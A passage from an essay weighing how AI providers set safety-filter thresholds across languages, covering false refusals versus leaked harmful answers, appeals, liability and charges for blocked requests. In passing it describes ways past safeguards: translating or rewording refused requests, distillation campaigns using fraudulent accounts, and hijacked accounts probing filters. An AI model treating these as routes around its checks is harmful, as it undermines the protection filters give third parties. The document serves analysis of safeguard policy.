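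The objection is strongest when the provider decides which filter to improve. Suppose A has 5 million requests for every 100,000 in B. Widening the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests in A from 3 to 3.1 would save about 62,000 units. Bringing B's filter up to A's current standard would save only 31,800. If both projects cost the same, a provider that looked only at totals would slightly improve A's filter, which is already better, and leave B's unchanged.

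### Priority to the worst-off population

Derek Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, in which a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Under this view, the same improvement should count for more if it goes to speakers of B, because they already get worse service. In the example, the provider would improve B's filter first only if losses to speakers of B counted about twice as much as losses to speakers of A.

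Giving priority to the worse off makes less difference to the thresholds. The provider can set B's threshold without changing A's, so if speakers of B suffer both kinds of error, the least-cost threshold is also the best one for them. But if B's leaks harm other people who are better off, priority means giving more weight to false refusals in B. Counting each one double halves the cost ratio to 50 and raises B's threshold from 1.24 to 1.71, which cuts false refusals from 22.9% to 11.4% but raises leakage from 22.5% to 38.4%.

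The language people speak is a crude guide to how badly off they are, though. A filter might work poorly in Icelandic while Icelandic speakers have excellent doctors. The worst-off individual is also often someone injured by a leak, rather than someone who gets a refusal. Giving priority to the worst-off population can therefore mean a more lenient filter in B, while giving priority to the worst-off person means a stricter one.

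### Equal error rates

People who want equal error rates argue that innocent users have an equally strong claim to an answer whatever their language, so they should all have the same chance of being wrongly refused. The argument for equal leakage is similar, but it starts from people's equal claim to protection.

Equalising error rates can leave the people it is meant to help worse off, as it does for B in the table, at 71,400 units. Equalising both rates by adding random errors in A would result in a loss of 113,200 units and would not help B.

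A defender can reply that nobody has to choose such bad versions. At a shared false refusal rate of 13.6%, innocent speakers of B get 13,400 refusals instead of the 22,600 they get under the least-cost rule. But innocent speakers of A get twice as many as under that rule, 120 more harmful requests get through in B, and the total error cost rises by 5,800 units. Reasonable people could accept this to give every innocent user the same chance of being refused, and no one can prove them wrong by arithmetic.

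### A cap on severe harm

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man called Jones, trapped by an accident in a television station's transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because the viewers' small losses don't add up to outweigh his large one.

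If that is right, and if a weapon's victims suffer far more than a refused user and never agreed to the risk, then no number of inconvenienced users can justify letting the requests through. The provider should first limit how many such requests get through, and minimise the total harm from errors only within that limit. Anthropic gave a related reason for accepting many false positives in biology, saying the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

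Societies don't generally live by this principle. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1965 of a "Decision for Accidents". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that we let people travel by car even though we know some will die, and that we could make life much safer by banning many more activities. Jones is also certain to suffer, while any one biology question has only a tiny chance of contributing to a death. No useful filter has zero leakage, so the provider has to choose a cap on leakage, such as 1% or 0.1%, which means weighing safety against usefulness.

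Some refusals in biology do serious harm, since slower vaccine research can lead to deaths. A cap still makes sense when the possible harm is so large and uncertain that any cost ratio would be a guess. But its burden falls on few people, mainly biologists and doctors who write in poorly supported languages.

### Whoever can prevent the error most cheaply

Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that the law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of preventing them. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* explains the book's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider": in some situations, whoever can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply should pay to prevent it.

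The reasoning is that somebody bears the cost of an error under any rule, and whoever bears it has a reason to prevent it. Society therefore gets the most prevention for its money by assigning the cost to the party that can prevent the error most cheaply.

Suppose a user in B can get past a false refusal by rewording or translating the question, which is a fifth as burdensome as the refusal. At the least-cost threshold, this burden comes to about 4,500 units per 100,000 requests, and it recurs every month. Rewording or translating does nothing about leaks, and the victim of a leak can usually do very little. A deployer can turn on fallback or choose another model, but only the provider can retrain the filter. Chu and colleagues needed 1,078 labelled prompts to do this for Taiwan. At $5 a prompt, the labels would be a one-time cost of about $5,400.

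Users can prevent some errors more easily than the provider can. A novelist whose question about poison looks sinister out of context can add "for a novel" in two seconds, although a poisoner can add the same words just as easily, so the filter can't rely on them much. Efficiency also leaves out part of what people owe each other. For example, a fine paid to the government could give the provider the right incentive without compensating the victim.

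Calabresi's principle works with any of the threshold rules because it determines who pays for the errors, not how many of each kind to accept. It seems most defensible to set a cap for weapons, minimize total cost for other harms with extra weight on badly served populations, and have the provider pay for the errors that remain.

### Could the provider offer no service instead?

A provider has reason to block a few subjects in Language B, but not to withdraw from the language altogether. At a cost ratio of 100, refusing every request in B has an error cost of 99,000 units, more than twice that of running the poor filter at its best threshold. At a ratio of 10,000, the best threshold already refuses 99% of harmless requests, so withdrawal would change little.

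A provider that already serves B and could fix its filter for a modest sum has a weaker excuse for stopping service to B than one that never offered the language has for staying out. One could still argue that nobody has a right to a chatbot. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common law of torts does not protect people's interest in getting help when they urgently need it.

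Withdrawal also stops the wrong people, because those who speak only B lose the service completely, while attackers and bilingual students can translate their requests into another language.

The case for withdrawal is stronger when the model barely works. In Dahir's tests, only 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to harmless Somali requests were helpful. Somali speakers would lose little if the provider withdrew that service, and a clear notice that the model doesn't support Somali would keep them from relying on nonsense. A provider could let adults accept a poorly filtered service when the risks fall on themselves, as with bad diet advice, but adults can't accept risks on behalf of strangers.

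Regulators who penalise unequal error rates only in the languages a company officially supports can accidentally encourage it to drop languages, because that is the cheapest way to comply. They could instead require a company that drops a language to publish the error rates that led to the decision and a date for reviewing it.

### Appeals and human review

In June 2026, Anthropic told users how to contest a mistaken block, in a statement reposted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. They could send feedback from Claude Code, click a thumbs-down button or, for requests through the developer platform, submit an appeal form. Anthropic said these reports would help it tune the classifiers. This mostly benefits later users, since the person who reports the error may have needed the answer that day.

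According to the statement, visible safeguards are also easier to get around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. Users therefore faced extra refusals because of this openness, though they could at least see them.

European law requires more of social media. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to handle complaints about removed posts free of charge and not to leave the decision entirely to automated systems. If a user takes the dispute to a certified outside body and wins, Article 21 makes the platform pay the fees. These duties don't apply to search engines, and the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as one.

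A reviewer who wrongly grants an appeal against an AI filter can release a dangerous answer, a risk that doesn't arise in appeals over a removed joke. At B's least-cost threshold, the filter refuses 22,636 harmless requests and 775 harmful ones. Suppose one in ten innocent users appeals and every attacker does. Reviewers then get about 3,040 appeals, a quarter of them for harmful requests. If they judge 90% correctly, they restore about 2,040 harmless answers but also release 78 harmful ones. At a cost ratio of 100, the harmful answers do nearly four times as much damage as the restored answers do good. Reviewers would have to judge 97% of appeals correctly for the good to equal the damage.

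If only one in ten attackers appeals, 77% accuracy is enough. An appeals system therefore depends heavily on discouraging attackers from using it, for example by asking for identification, which ./techtipsy objected to. A provider can reduce this problem by asking for identification only in appeals about dangerous subjects and deciding the rest based on the account's history.

Accuracy depends on reviewers who know the language. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in under-served languages to people who speak them, instead of acting on those cases automatically. They also warn that a platform shouldn't conclude its users are safe because its system flags nothing in a language it handles poorly. They cite Amnesty International's 2023 finding that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms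 amplified that content.

This work can seriously harm reviewers. In 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports in court showing that more than 140 of the moderators had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. When a language has only a few reviewers, each sees a larger share of the worst material, so the provider should count their care, rotation and pay as part of the cost of serving the language.

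### Paying for native data

The communities involved have asked for a role in building the data. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech data in fifteen African languages, relied on native speakers who knew the local culture. It notes that people in the Global South had experienced both censorship by keyword filters that ignored context and an absence of moderation. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the project treats local collection and annotation as necessary for measuring these systems properly.

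Sabadin and colleagues want funders to pay for native-speaker data on scams, coercion and grooming, which hardly exists outside a few languages. They also want test sets that communities own and no single vendor controls. Providers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their traffic, so that no company pays the whole cost of data its rivals can also use. The communities would have to keep the test sets private, because developers could otherwise train on them and make the scores much less reliable.

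Spending on data is the only way to shift the burden that can reduce both kinds of error at once. Sabadin and colleagues add that a developer shouldn't consider a fix for one community's false positives finished until it has measured how the fix affects that community's protection.

### Liability

Courts are much more likely to compensate the victim of a leak than a user who got a refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tort law protects people's bodies and property but generally doesn't compensate purely economic losses when the claimant's property is undamaged.

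This imbalance could make filters too strict. If the provider has to pay for all the harm from leaks but bears only a tenth of the cost of false refusals, through customers who leave, it will act as if the cost ratio were 1,000 instead of 100. In Language B it will refuse 79% of harmless requests, and the true total cost there will rise from 45,100 to 78,900 units. That is worse than the shared threshold of 2 with no liability at all. Liability for leaks therefore needs to be combined with something that discourages false refusals, such as refunds, a contractual limit on their rate or penalties from a regulator.

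Victims may also struggle to collect what the law allows. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI, such as one where scammers cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system, and 36% of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked for the fault to be divided again. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted, at least some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of all of it moving to the deployer.

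A small change in the division of fault can matter a great deal, because American states differ in how they calculate damages from it. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to a scammer who has disappeared, 25% to the deployer and 5% to the victim for not checking the story.

| Rule | Victim can collect |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $25,000 |
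| Joint and several liability, so either defendant can owe the full award | $95,000 |
| Contributory negligence, which bars a victim with any fault | $0 |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. They found that participants rarely moved their fault percentages across a legal cut-off after learning its consequences, so they see little risk that juries would change their findings of fault to avoid the rule. But the study used written scenarios, and real jurors hear lawyers argue. The proposal would also make the deployer pay for most of a criminal's share, which gives the deployer a stronger incentive to refuse too many requests.

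Nguyen and colleagues report that Colorado's 2026 law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, in discrimination cases over consequential decisions that automated systems materially influence. This rule would probably not apply to an ordinary chatbot refusal.

Proving carelessness may be too slow and uncertain for the most serious leaks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for developers, but only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Under such a rule, the developer pays even if it was careful, but only up to a ceiling, and nobody else is liable. The ceiling makes the risk easier to insure, but victims or the public bear any loss above it.

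Lawsuits could also discourage the reporting that would help speakers of Language B. A provider that publishes a 50% leakage rate for B gives a victim's lawyer good evidence that it knew about the danger, while a provider that never tested B can plead ignorance. Courts or legislators could remove that advantage by making testing in every language a provider serves part of its duty of reasonable care.

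### Charging for blocked requests

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output, as Bricken and colleagues explained at the time. It now charges for some of them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories:

| Reason for the block | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
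| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the purpose of charging for blocked requests is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that the charged categories are those with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The deterrence argument is reasonable in principle, because if blocked requests are free, an attacker can try thousands of wordings and pay only for the ones that work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes campaigns that used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to collect Claude's output at scale, and charging for every attempt makes such campaigns more expensive.

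Whether the charge deters attackers depends on its size, though. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a 400-token prompt costs 0.4 cents, so 10,000 attempts cost $40. That won't deter anyone who is serious about a biological weapon. It could matter more to a company that sends tens of millions of requests to copy a model. An honest researcher who attaches 200,000 tokens of documents would pay $2 for a single block, 500 times what the attacker pays for each short prompt.

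Even when a filter's false positive rate is low, most of the people charged for refusals may not be attackers. At a threshold of 2, Language A's filter refuses 2.3% of harmless requests, but these make up 73% of its refusals. To justify the charge, Anthropic would need to publish the share of charged blocks that were mistakes. Its two explanations also differ slightly. The help page refers to low false positive *rates*, while the developer page refers to low *volumes* of false positives, which a category can have simply because few people ask about it.

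Anthropic doesn't count blocks on dual-use biology as false positives, and it advises against using Fable for professional biology research. A vaccine researcher may therefore pay for a refusal that the company counts as correct in its statistics. Anthropic acknowledges on its developer page that beneficial life-sciences work and benign machine-learning work can trigger refusals in categories it charges for.

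The third charged category can block developers who aren't trying to copy the model. According to Anthropic, these blocks usually come from prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning, for example in a "reasoning" field of a structured answer. The wording may be in a system prompt or tool description that the user never sees. This category has no recommended fallback model, so the customer pays and gets no answer until somebody rewrites the prompt. Here the deployer is the party that can most easily prevent the error, once it knows what went wrong.

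When a biology request is blocked, a customer with fallback turned on can pay twice, once for the blocked request and once for the weaker model's answer. Anthropic gives a credit, but it covers only the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic also tries to send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model, which avoids repeated charges. Blocked requests still count against the customer's rate limits.

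Some customers may not notice the charges. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says in the documentation for its testing software that when a request is blocked before any output and a fallback model answers, the software's cost estimates leave out the charge for the block. The person who pays may also not have sent the request. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) reports that criminals have used malware to take over Claude sessions and run up usage at the owner's expense. If they used those sessions to probe the safeguards, the account owner would pay the charge meant to deter them.

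The charge could also fall unevenly across languages. At the least-cost thresholds, innocent speakers of B would get 3.4 times as many charged refusals as speakers of A. Because customers pay by the token, each mistaken refusal could cost more in languages such as Odia, which need far more tokens than English.

Anthropic could keep much of the deterrent and still refund honest customers. Refunds to established accounts would be harder to exploit than a few free blocks a month, which an attacker could multiply by opening hundreds of fake accounts. They also avoid the main difficulty with appeals, because a refund returns the money without releasing the answer. If a reviewer wrongly refunds an attacker, Anthropic loses a few cents, so it can give customers the benefit of the doubt.
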